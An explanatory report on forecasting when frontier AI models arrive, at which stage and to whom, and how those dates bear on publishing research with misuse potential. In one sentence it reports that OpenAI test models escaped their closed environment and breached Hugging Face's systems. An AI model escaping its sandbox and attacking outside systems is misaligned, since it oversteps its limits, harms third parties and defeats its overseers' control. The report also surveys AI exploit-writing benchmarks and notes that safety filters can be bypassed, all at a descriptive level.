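# Forecasting when new frontier AI models will arrive, and what the dates mean for when to publish research

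## What an arrival date is and why it could matter to a publication decision

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In late 2026, most frontier models are large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies build them, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and new versions come out several times a year. Customers, investors and governments try to guess when the next one will appear. Researchers also have reason to care about the date, because it could affect their decisions about what to publish.

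Some research has misuse potential, meaning that its findings, methods or data could help someone cause serious harm as well as do good. A description of an unrepaired flaw in a web browser helps the browser's maker fix it, but also helps criminals break in. A technique for altering a virus may help vaccine designers, but also someone who wants a more dangerous virus. A researcher with such a result can publish it at once, withhold it, or tell the people able to fix the problem first and the public after an agreed period, which security researchers call coordinated disclosure. A stronger AI model might change which of these choices does the least harm. If so, the researcher needs some idea of when that model will arrive, and "arrive" can refer to several events that happen months apart.

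The models that count as "frontier" change as better ones come out. The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. (Any score of this kind is a capability index.) OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, held the top place on this index for about a year. Among later models, OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, for slightly more than three months. An argument based on what the best model can do today may therefore soon be out of date.

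A model generation is a step that a developer marks with a new main version number, such as GPT-5 to GPT-6. Generations are easy to discuss and bet on, but the developer chooses the number, and it is a poor measure of the change. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 on its Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5.5, released eight months later in the same generation, at about 158. The change from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 was also uneven across abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the first GPT-6 model, reports that Astra scored 61.2 on one general index, compared with 60.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%. Whether GPT-6 was a large step depends on which of these abilities a given piece of research makes dangerous.

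### The stages at which a model arrives

An arrival date is the first day a stated group of people can use a model. The date is not well defined unless the forecaster names the group. An announcement does not count as an arrival. Epoch AI's data list two dates for OpenAI's o3, a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. A forecaster who confused the two would have been wrong by almost four months.

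**Training ends.** To make a model, a developer adjusts its parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine how it behaves, over a very long computation. The total number of calculations is the training compute. The model first learns from a large body of text, then goes through further training that turns it into a useful assistant. Training can end long before the public sees anything. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*, GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022, and the first ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on it, came out that November. The end of training can also be unclear, because developers save snapshots of a model during training, use some of them, and continue training. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that on 28 August it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Six days later, it launched the version it already had.

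**Staff use it.** Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. The model's safety document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), came out six weeks later, on 7 April. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI described evaluations of Astra over the previous few days and paused internal activities with the model that did not meet its new security rules, so staff were working with Astra at least 27 days before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions an initial period of restricted deployment before wider internal use.

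At this stage, a model can affect outsiders before any of them can use it. In July 2026, the public learned that OpenAI models under test had escaped from their closed environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Astra was not one of those models.

**Selected outsiders get the model.** In a limited release, chosen users get access before the general public. Anthropic decided in April not to put Mythos Preview on general sale, mainly because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it offered the model to partners that maintain important software. This program, Project Glasswing, began with roughly 50 organisations, and Anthropic announced on 2 June that it would add about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI likewise started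 Astra with a limited set of organisations on 3 September. The practice was spreading by the spring. CSET, a Georgetown research center, summarised a TIME article that gave Mythos and a second model, GPT-Rosalind, as examples (*'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, 2026).

**The public gets it.** On 9 June, nine weeks after the limited release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, described it as the first widespread release from the more powerful tier. For GPT-6, the gap between limited and public release depends on who counts as the public. OpenAI promised Astra to paying ChatGPT customers within days of 3 September, and AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced on 8 September that users of Amazon's cloud service could get it.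 OpenAI then lists two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone" on 7 October. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) reported that paying subscribers got Sol in the main chat window that day and that free users would get Luna from the next day, so the release "for everyone" did not include Astra.

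A public launch can also leave out the ability that worries people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 covers both that model and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but went only to vetted partners. Fable 5 has extra filters. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the public got roughly what it already had on such tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement for their release on 1 September. OpenAI achieved much the same result by having Astra refuse to write demonstration attacks at launch, though it would review and patch code. Filters can fail. Anthropic judged that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult "though not impossible".

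**An open-weight model matches it.** An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot monitor or cut off this use. This may be the arrival that matters for an attacker who cannot get past a company's filters.

Open-weight models have matched closed ones fairly quickly, though estimates of the lag differ. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average on its general index. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the lag in hacking skills was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 465* that the lower figure comes from 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude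 Opus 4.6, which is 4.3 months older. The lag was somewhat longer on exercises that require a long chain of steps. AISI's US counterpart, CAISI (2026), judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the two models behind AISI's range, was about eight months behind the frontier in general capability. The same model can therefore match the frontier of different months, depending on the test.

An open-weight model can have two arrival dates, one for its online service and one for its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. TechInformed later confirmed that the weights were out, and noted that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks during the two agencies' tests. The agencies also found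 Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models at hacking, so there was not yet an open-weight model that matched Mythos.

The table lists the dates together. Its last row is simply the date of the first limited release plus the four to eight months above.

| Who can use the model | Anthropic's Mythos class | OpenAI's GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | 24 February 2026 (early version of Mythos Preview) | by 7 August 2026 (Astra) |
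| Selected organisations | 7 April (Mythos Preview) | 3 September (Astra) |
| Paying customers in general | 9 June (Fable 5, with filters) | by 8 September (Astra, with refusals) |
| Free ChatGPT users | – | 8 October (Luna, a smaller model) |
| Anyone, through an open-weight match | August to December 2026, if the usual lag holds | January to May 2027, if the usual lag holds |

The early end of the range for Mythos is probably too early. Epoch AI separately analyzed about fifteen hacking benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. A model that far ahead should take longer than average to match.

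### Four ways the date could bear on a paper

*The new model may make the finding easier to use.* Someone who reads about a weakness in a program still has to turn the description into a working attack, which is the hard part for most readers. Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos Preview separates finding weaknesses from building attacks with them, and the public evidence shows a real jump in building attacks. OpenAI's tests of Astra also show a jump. With its safeguards off, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models may have seen those old flaws during training, so OpenAI assembled a second set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On that set, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. These are laboratory results, with nobody defending the target, and they don't show how many real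 attacks would follow. They do suggest that the same published paragraph becomes more useful to an unskilled reader once that reader has such a model.

The worry also covers biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people seeking such weapons. It placed the model below its threshold for designing new ones, but called that judgment less clear than for earlier models.

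*The new model may rediscover the finding.* Independent rediscovery means that someone else, or an AI model, reaches an unpublished finding without access to it. If that is about to happen, withholding a paper gains little time. The evidence is strong for software flaws. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack, and OpenAI then began telling the software's maintainers. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months. In mathematics, Julia Stadlmann had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 240 apart, improving on a bound of 246 that had stood for more than a decade, and Astra helped lower the bound to 186. Results that depend on laboratory work should be harder for a model to reach alone, because it can propose an experiment but needs someone to carry it out.

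*The paper may help developers build the model sooner.* A cheaper way to train models, for instance, could bring forward the next model's arrival, along with any dangers it carries. Anthropic has acted on this general worry by giving Fable 5 filters against requests that would speed up frontier AI development, such as help in building the software that spreads training over many machines. The company said other developers might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though it remains uncertain how severe the risk is. Publishing a training method gives developers some of the same help without a filter. It is hard to judge how much one paper can matter compared with everything else these companies spend and know.

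*Defenders may be able to use the time before a model arrives to prepare.* *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reported on the day that Anthropic's stated reason for limiting the release of Mythos Preview was to give the software industry time to get ready. The same reasoning applies to a paper. If its author tells the maintainers of a program about a flaw in March and they distribute a repair in May, an attacker who first gets a strong model in June gains little from the published details. If the attacker gets the model in April, attackers know of the flaw before the repair is available.

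The four can support opposite decisions. If a stronger model is three months away, the prospect of easier misuse is a reason to hold the paper back, but the likelihood that the result will be rediscovered is a reason to publish now and warn defenders. Knowing only that the model is "close" therefore doesn't tell an author whether to publish.

### Each connection has its own date

A paper can speed up a model only while the developer can still use what it contains. The relevant date is therefore the end of training or, more strictly, the point at which the developer settles how training will go. For a method that shapes the first and largest part of training, that point comes months before any release, since OpenAI is unlikely to redesign a run on more than 100,000 chips once it has started. For a method used in the later stages, it may come as late as the final snapshot. A training method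 published on 30 August 2026 came too late for the version of Astra that OpenAI launched four days later. It might still have helped the next version, whose training had just restarted, so the decision about when to publish should have been based on that version's schedule.

Rediscovery can begin as soon as anyone points the model at the right problem, and the developer's staff are the first people able to do so. OpenAI published the news of the two flaws Astra found on 1 September, before any customer had the model. A researcher who had been keeping either flaw secret and expected no one else to find it before launch day would have been wrong. OpenAI's staff reported what the model found, whereas a criminal would not, so a secret may stop being exclusive well before it becomes dangerous. An author needs to know when staff get access to judge whether withholding is still useful, and when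 hostile users could run the same search to judge the risk of harm from rediscovery.

Defenders need to know how long they have, which depends on a start date and an end date. The period starts, at the latest, when they get the model or when an author warns them. A careful defender will assume that it ends when the general public gets the model, because filters sometimes fail. The time between limited and general release was 63 days for the Mythos class and about five days for Astra, counting to the Amazon release. The organisations that Anthropic added to Glasswing on 2 June had a week before Fable 5 came out. Filters and refusals probably gave defenders more time than this for both the Mythos class and Astra. But an author who relies on that extra time depends on safeguards that somebody else runs and can change. OpenAI, for example, said on launch day that it planned to loosen some of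 Astra's restrictions for defensive users within weeks.

A new model makes misuse easier once the people likely to do harm can use the relevant ability without restrictions. The general release date is a poor guide to this when the public version routes hacking questions to an older model. The date to estimate is usually when an open-weight model matches the new one on that particular skill, which is months after launch on the figures above. Unrestricted access would come sooner if someone found a reliable way around the filters, or if a developer released a comparable model without them. For an attacker who needs only a smaller improvement, a model already on sale may be enough, in which case the next arrival changes little.

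A researcher who asked in January 2026 when "the next big Anthropic model" would arrive could have been told February, April, June, or the second half of the year, and each answer would have been correct for somebody. Asking when GPT-6 would be out was ambiguous in the same way, because free users got access five weeks after the first organisations did, and to a different model. Skill in estimating can't fix an ambiguous question. A researcher with a paper on browser flaws might instead ask when someone outside the developer will first be able to run, without filters, a model that turns a published description into a working attack as reliably as Astra did in OpenAI's tests. That date is harder to forecast than a product launch, and fewer people are trying to forecast it, but her decision depends on it.

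## Projecting a date from past releases, training compute and test scores

The researcher with a paper on browser flaws wants to know when attackers will have a certain ability. The common methods instead project the date of a related event: the next launch, a training run of a given size, or a given test score. Each method extends a series of past dates into the future, and the arithmetic is simple enough that anyone can check which assumption changes the answer.

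### Counting the months between releases

The quickest method is to average the gaps between a developer's past releases and add the average to the latest date:

next date = latest date + (latest date − earliest date) / number of gaps

About 8 months passed between GPT-1 and GPT-2, then 15.5 months until GPT-3, 33.5 until GPT-4 and 29 until GPT-5, a mean of 21.5 months. Adding that mean to GPT-5's release date of 7 August 2025 gives a projected date of late May 2027 for GPT-6. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, almost nine months earlier.

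The dates in the middle cancel out of this formula, so the forecast for GPT-6 depends on the launch dates of GPT-1 and GPT-5 and on how many models OpenAI chose to give a whole number in between. For example, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version until November. Using the later date changes the first two gaps to roughly 17 and 6.5 months but does not change the forecast.

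Someone who had applied the method after each earlier generation would have done no better:

| Latest model | Mean gap so far | Projected date of the next | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11.75 months | May 2021 | March 2023 | 22 months too early |
| GPT-4 | 19 months | October 2024 | August 2025 | 10 months too early |
| GPT-5 | 21.5 months | May 2027 | September 2026 | 9 months too late |

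A range would have been safer than a single date. If the four gaps between releases behave like draws from one bell curve, they imply an interquartile range for GPT-6 of July 2026 to March 2028. (The interquartile range is the middle half of a forecast, and a well-calibrated forecaster's outcomes should fall outside it half the time.) September 2026 is inside that range. But a twenty-month range is little use to someone deciding whether to delay a paper by three months.

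Counting every numbered release works much better. By Epoch AI's dates, Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 came out 70 days after that. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in six steps over 336 days, or 56 days per step on average. Adding 56 days to GPT-5.6's release date of 9 July 2026 gives 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched Astra. The exact match was luck, since the six gaps ranged from 28 to 98 days, and leaving out GPT-5.3, which Epoch AI lists only in a coding version, moves the projected date to 14 September. Still, the interquartile range spans six weeks, from mid-August to late September.

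Astra arrived when OpenAI's next model was expected, but nine months earlier than expected for its next generation. The release dates did not indicate which version number OpenAI would give it.

Short gaps between releases also change. After Opus 4.7, a projection from the two previous gaps put Opus 4.8 in late June 2026, but Anthropic released it on 28 May.

The average also needs adjusting as time passes without a release. If GPT-6 had still not been released in December 2026, sixteen months after GPT-5, a forecaster would have had to drop the two of the four past gaps that were shorter than sixteen months. The other two average 31 months, so the projected date would have jumped from May 2027 to March 2028 although nothing had happened. People who answer questions on forecasting sites such as Metaculus can use rumours and company hints to make such jumps smaller. An average of past gaps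 can't take these into account, because it contains no information about why a model takes as long as it does.

### Projecting training compute

One reason models take time is that developers have improved them largely by spending more calculations on training. If the compute in the largest training runs grows by a constant factor each year, the date at which it reaches a given amount is

t = t₀ + ln(C/C₀) / ln(g)

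Here C₀ is the training compute of a model released at time t₀, C is the training compute whose date we want to project, and g is the factor by which training compute grows each year. The fraction is the number of years that growth from C₀ to C takes.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of g = 5 per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes ln(10)/ln(5) = 2.30/1.61 = 1.43 years, or 17 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for g is 4 to 6, so a tenfold increase would take 20 months at fourfold annual growth and 15 months at sixfold.

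Calculating a date from the formula requires a starting model. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which xAI trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations and released in July 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a model trained with ten times as many calculations should come out around mid-December 2026. The 90% interval for g gives a range from late October 2026 to early March 2027.

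The true uncertainty is larger. Leading companies mostly keep their training compute secret, so C₀ is usually an outsider's estimate, and a factor-of-two error in it moves the date by five months. A company may already have done a larger training run than Grok 4's without anyone outside knowing. If Grok 4 was above the trend when it came out, projecting from it makes every later date too early.

The growth rate may change as well. The growth comes from more chips, better chips and longer training runs, and run length has a practical limit. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve during a run, so beyond some length a developer would do better to start later. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025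 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, g falls from 5 to 5/1.4, or about 3.6, and a tenfold step takes 22 months. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

More chips require more data centres. A one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million US homes, takes about 2.1 years to build. Sites in Epoch AI's data took from 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt, though the 1-year figure is xAI's own projection. Since construction usually takes longer than the 17 months between tenfold steps, a developer has to start building for the next step before the current one is finished.

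Epoch AI tracks data center construction through satellite images, permits and company statements. It assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, or longer if the cooling or power equipment is late. If builders finish a roof on 1 January 2027, the site should start operating around the end of May. A three-month training run starting then would end in August, and a nine-month run in February 2028. Testing would follow. These dates apply to one site, but a developer can also spread a run over several sites or add chips partway through.

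Plans for the biggest sites suggest fivefold growth will be hard to maintain. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The capacity of the largest single site would therefore grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year.

World supply is growing at a similar rate. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading companies' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the supply. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A dollar also buys about 49% more chip performance each year,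 so their computing power may be growing four- to sixfold a year, although much of it serves customers instead of training models. Epoch AI points out that this faster growth cannot last once a few companies use most of the world's AI chips. Their growth would then depend on total production.

| Assumed growth in training compute | Reason to assume it | A tenfold step takes |
|---|---|---|
| 6× a year | top of Epoch AI's interval | 15 months |
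| 5× | Epoch AI's central figure | 17 months |
| 4× | bottom of the interval | 20 months |
| 3.6× | runs stop getting longer | 22 months |
| 2.5× | training grows only as fast as chip sales do now | 30 months |

Even a correct date for a training run would not give the date of GPT-7, because version numbers are not tied to fixed amounts of compute. OpenAI used the name "GPT-6" for Astra and for the smaller Sol and Luna, so "the training compute of GPT-6" does not refer to one quantity.

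More compute does not guarantee a better model. Grok 4 scored 146.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly below the 147.1 that OpenAI's o3 had scored three months earlier, and GPT-5 scored 150 a month later. Much of the difference between models comes from how well developers use their compute. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, with an interval from a half to a sixth. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in training compute, that gives a fifteenfold yearly increase in what some researchers call effective compute, so a tenfold increase takes only 10 months. A forecaster who cares about what a model can do needs the growth rate of effective compute, but it is much less certain than that of training compute, so it may be simpler to measure ability directly.

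### Extending a line of test scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most convenient measure for this. A single test is useful for only a short time, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI therefore estimates the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models together, from whatever results overlap. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and requires at least four test results for each model. Ten points are meant to be an equally large step anywhere on the scale, so a straight line is a reasonable first guess:

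t = t₀ + (S − S₀) / r

S₀ is the score at time t₀, S the score of interest, and r the number of points gained per year.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long series of written steps before they answer. At that rate, a ten-point gain takes about 9 months. The rate was slightly lower between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, when the record rose by 12.4 points in just under a year. That is about 12.5 points a year, or about 10 months for ten points. Models without this kind of reasoning gained only 6 points a year, so the same gain would take them 20 months.

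Ten points is a little less than the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, which came out eight months apart. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found a similar gap, a median of 10.45 points, between the models evaluated in 12,668 academic papers and the best model available at the time of each evaluation. An author who relies on published evaluations to judge what attackers can do today may therefore start the projection too low.

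Epoch AI's trend line predicted Astra's score well. Epoch fitted it to 13 record-setting models, the last from June 2026. For 3 September, the line gives 165.3 (90% interval 162.0 to 170.8). Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166, 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and about three weeks ahead of the line.

The next record was much further from the trend line. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The line was at 168 that week and was not projected to reach 174 until April 2027. The score was barely inside the 90% interval, whose upper end was 174.05.

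Such misses matter more for dates than for scores, because the line is not very steep. It reaches 170 at about New Year 2027. The upper edge of its interval reached 170 in mid-August 2026, and the lower edge will reach it around mid-April 2027 if it keeps its slope, so the plausible dates for that score span eight months.

The projected date also depends on the starting point. For a target of 176, ten points above Astra, counting from Astra at 14 points a year gives late May 2027, and extending Epoch AI's fitted line gives early June. Counting from Fable 5.2, which is only two points below the target, gives early January. The fitted line is the better starting point if Fable 5.2 was a lucky jump that the next few models will not repeat, and Fable 5.2 is better if progress has sped up. One model is too little evidence to choose between them.

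Part of the jump may come from how Epoch AI calculates the index. It changed its method on 4 November, a week before the newsletter. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, argues that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the results depend on how the calculation treats perfect scores, which are more common among the strongest models. Scores moved before the change too, because Epoch AI recalculates all of them as new results come in. Lee reported a score of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and by 23 October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 166, a difference equal to seven weeks on the trend.

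The largest errors come when the slope changes. The trend line for models without reasoning stood at 132.4 at the start of September 2024 and, if extended, would reach 150 in mid-2027. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. Fitting the older scores more carefully would not have prevented that error, because a new way of training and using models caused it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves for AI progress, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on releases over the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. On three of four measures of ability, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers could not settle on a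 precise growth rate. The fourth measure, from a test that allows a model five attempts at writing working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the change. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train on them, so it would be risky to apply 14 points a year to laboratory biology.

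The forecaster also has to choose when the slope changes. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the break in April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. There may have been another break since. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported on a study of the index that Anthropic keeps for its own models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thought that AI's own contribution to research had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. If progress across the whole frontier also sped up 1.9-fold, a ten-point gain would take four and a half months.

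A general score is also an average over skills. Lee gives Astra a record 170 on mathematics. On software engineering, Astra has 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point gap between Astra's scores equals about five months of general progress. Epoch AI publishes a separate cybersecurity index, which is a better starting point for an author with a paper on software flaws.

### The length of task a model can finish

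METR measures progress in hours. It records how long skilled people take over a set of software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon. It has grown by doubling, so the projection again uses a logarithm:

t = t₀ + d × log₂(H/H₀)

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's current estimate of the horizon doubling time as about 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. A 48-hour horizon is two doublings away, so the projected date is 21 October 2026, with a range of 1 September to 18 December across the interval.

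The choice of period affects the projected date even more. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over its whole series of models. At that rate, models would reach the 48-hour horizon in March 2027.

The recent rate agrees closely with the Epoch Capabilities Index. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, and at 14 points a year, that gain takes about 130 days. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both measures rely heavily on programming and cover many of the same models. If developers have trained models especially hard on programming, both trends will overstate the rate of progress on other work.

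ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the trend depends on estimates of how long the tasks take humans. METR treats these times as exact, although some come from very few attempts and some are guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 129 days per doubling, this would make the date for any given horizon about five months earlier or later. The trend is therefore better for estimating how long a doubling will take than for dating the first model that can do a week's work.

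Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always make it harder by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a fixed relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for models. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the fast growth in the early years. Outside that range, the usual assumption of a fixed relation fitted fairly well, which gives some support to projections from today's models.

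The more serious problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks. In January it already had relatively few that the latest models could not do. Metavert adds that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes, because the model had not solved the task legitimately. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. A forecaster can still calculate a date for a 48-hour horizon, but it may be impossible to check afterwards whether the forecast was right.

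### When open-weight models catch up

Forecasters usually date an open-weight match by adding a lag to the closed model's date:

open-weight date = closed-model date + lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first closed model to reach that level, on 5 March, so the lag was 133 days, or a little over four months. The lag was seven months for GLM-5.2 and eight and a half for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both from the spring and early summer of 2026, but only 34 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Individual lags therefore vary widely around an average of four months, partly because closed models are released at irregular intervals.

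The latest estimate of open-weight models' lag in hacking skills is longer than the general average. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Adding that lag to Astra's launch date gives March or early April 2027 for an open-weight model with Astra's hacking skills. The true date may be later, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to well-known tests, which would make the measured lag too short.

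But an attacker may not need a model as good as Astra. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had written but which had not yet reached users. This result matters more than the average lag for an author with a paper on browser flaws, because at least some of the ability she is worried about is already available without a company's filters.

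The lag may also change. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight-line projection had it reaching zero around 3 December 2026, about six months after he wrote.

Dborin did not take the date seriously, and he showed why by repeating the calculation on 18 separate tests. In coding, the gap had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other tests it had grown moderately. The average across all 18 was nearly flat, at just under five months. A forecaster using the same method and models could predict that open-weight models would catch up by Christmas or that they never would, depending on which tests the forecaster counted.

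The flat line was closer to what happened. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. All four are closed models. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of professional tasks, in a comparison that included new Chinese models. On 3 December, the best open-weight models were still months behind the best closed ones.

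The comparison is imperfect because Artificial Analysis had changed its index in the meantime. EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026) reported that the 27 October version added two tests and upgraded three others. Private questions are harder to train for, so the change may have widened the measured gap if open-weight models had gained more than closed ones from familiar tests. But the straight line was a poor guide even on the old index. Extended a few months past 3 December, it would have put open-weight models ahead of closed ones by a steadily growing margin, and Dborin's coding results are no reason to expect that outside coding.

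## Using forecasting questions, and what GPT-5 and GPT-6 showed about them

People can consider information that these formulas leave out, such as a leaked schedule or a delay for safety tests, and forecasting sites collect their judgments. On Metaculus, a user proposes a question, such as when OpenAI will release GPT-6, and defines what counts as an answer. Each forecaster then spreads 100% of probability over the possible dates. Metaculus combines these forecasts into one, giving newer ones more weight, and calls the result the community prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes it as a "wisdom of crowds" aggregation. After the event, forecasters earn points based on how much probability they put near the true date.

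Metaculus usually displays three dates from the merged curve: the median, with the event equally likely to happen before or after it, and the lower and upper quartiles, which mark the ends of the interquartile range. In October 2025, the median for GPT-6 was 9 March 2027 and the lower quartile was 26 September 2026. Someone who planned publication using only the median would have missed that the crowd gave GPT-6 a one-in-four chance of arriving within about eleven months.

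### What counts as a release

Metaculus users wrote two main questions on GPT-5. *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) covered the announcement, and *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024) covered access. Both events happened on 7 August 2025, so the difference didn't matter for GPT-5. For o3, access came almost four months after the announcement.

Wording matters just as much in prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if something happens by a given day. If the sum is a dollar, a price of 59 cents implies a probability of about 59%. Traders use real money on Polymarket and play money on Manifold. Polymarket's terms for GPT-6, which Hyperview reproduces, required OpenAI to make the model available to the general public. An open beta would count, but a closed one would not. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to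 as "GPT-6" before June 1st, 2026?* required only that some users have commercial access. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Oct 2025?* was much stricter. If OpenAI was still restricting access on the last day, most existing paying accounts had to be able to use the model, and a smaller version did not count.

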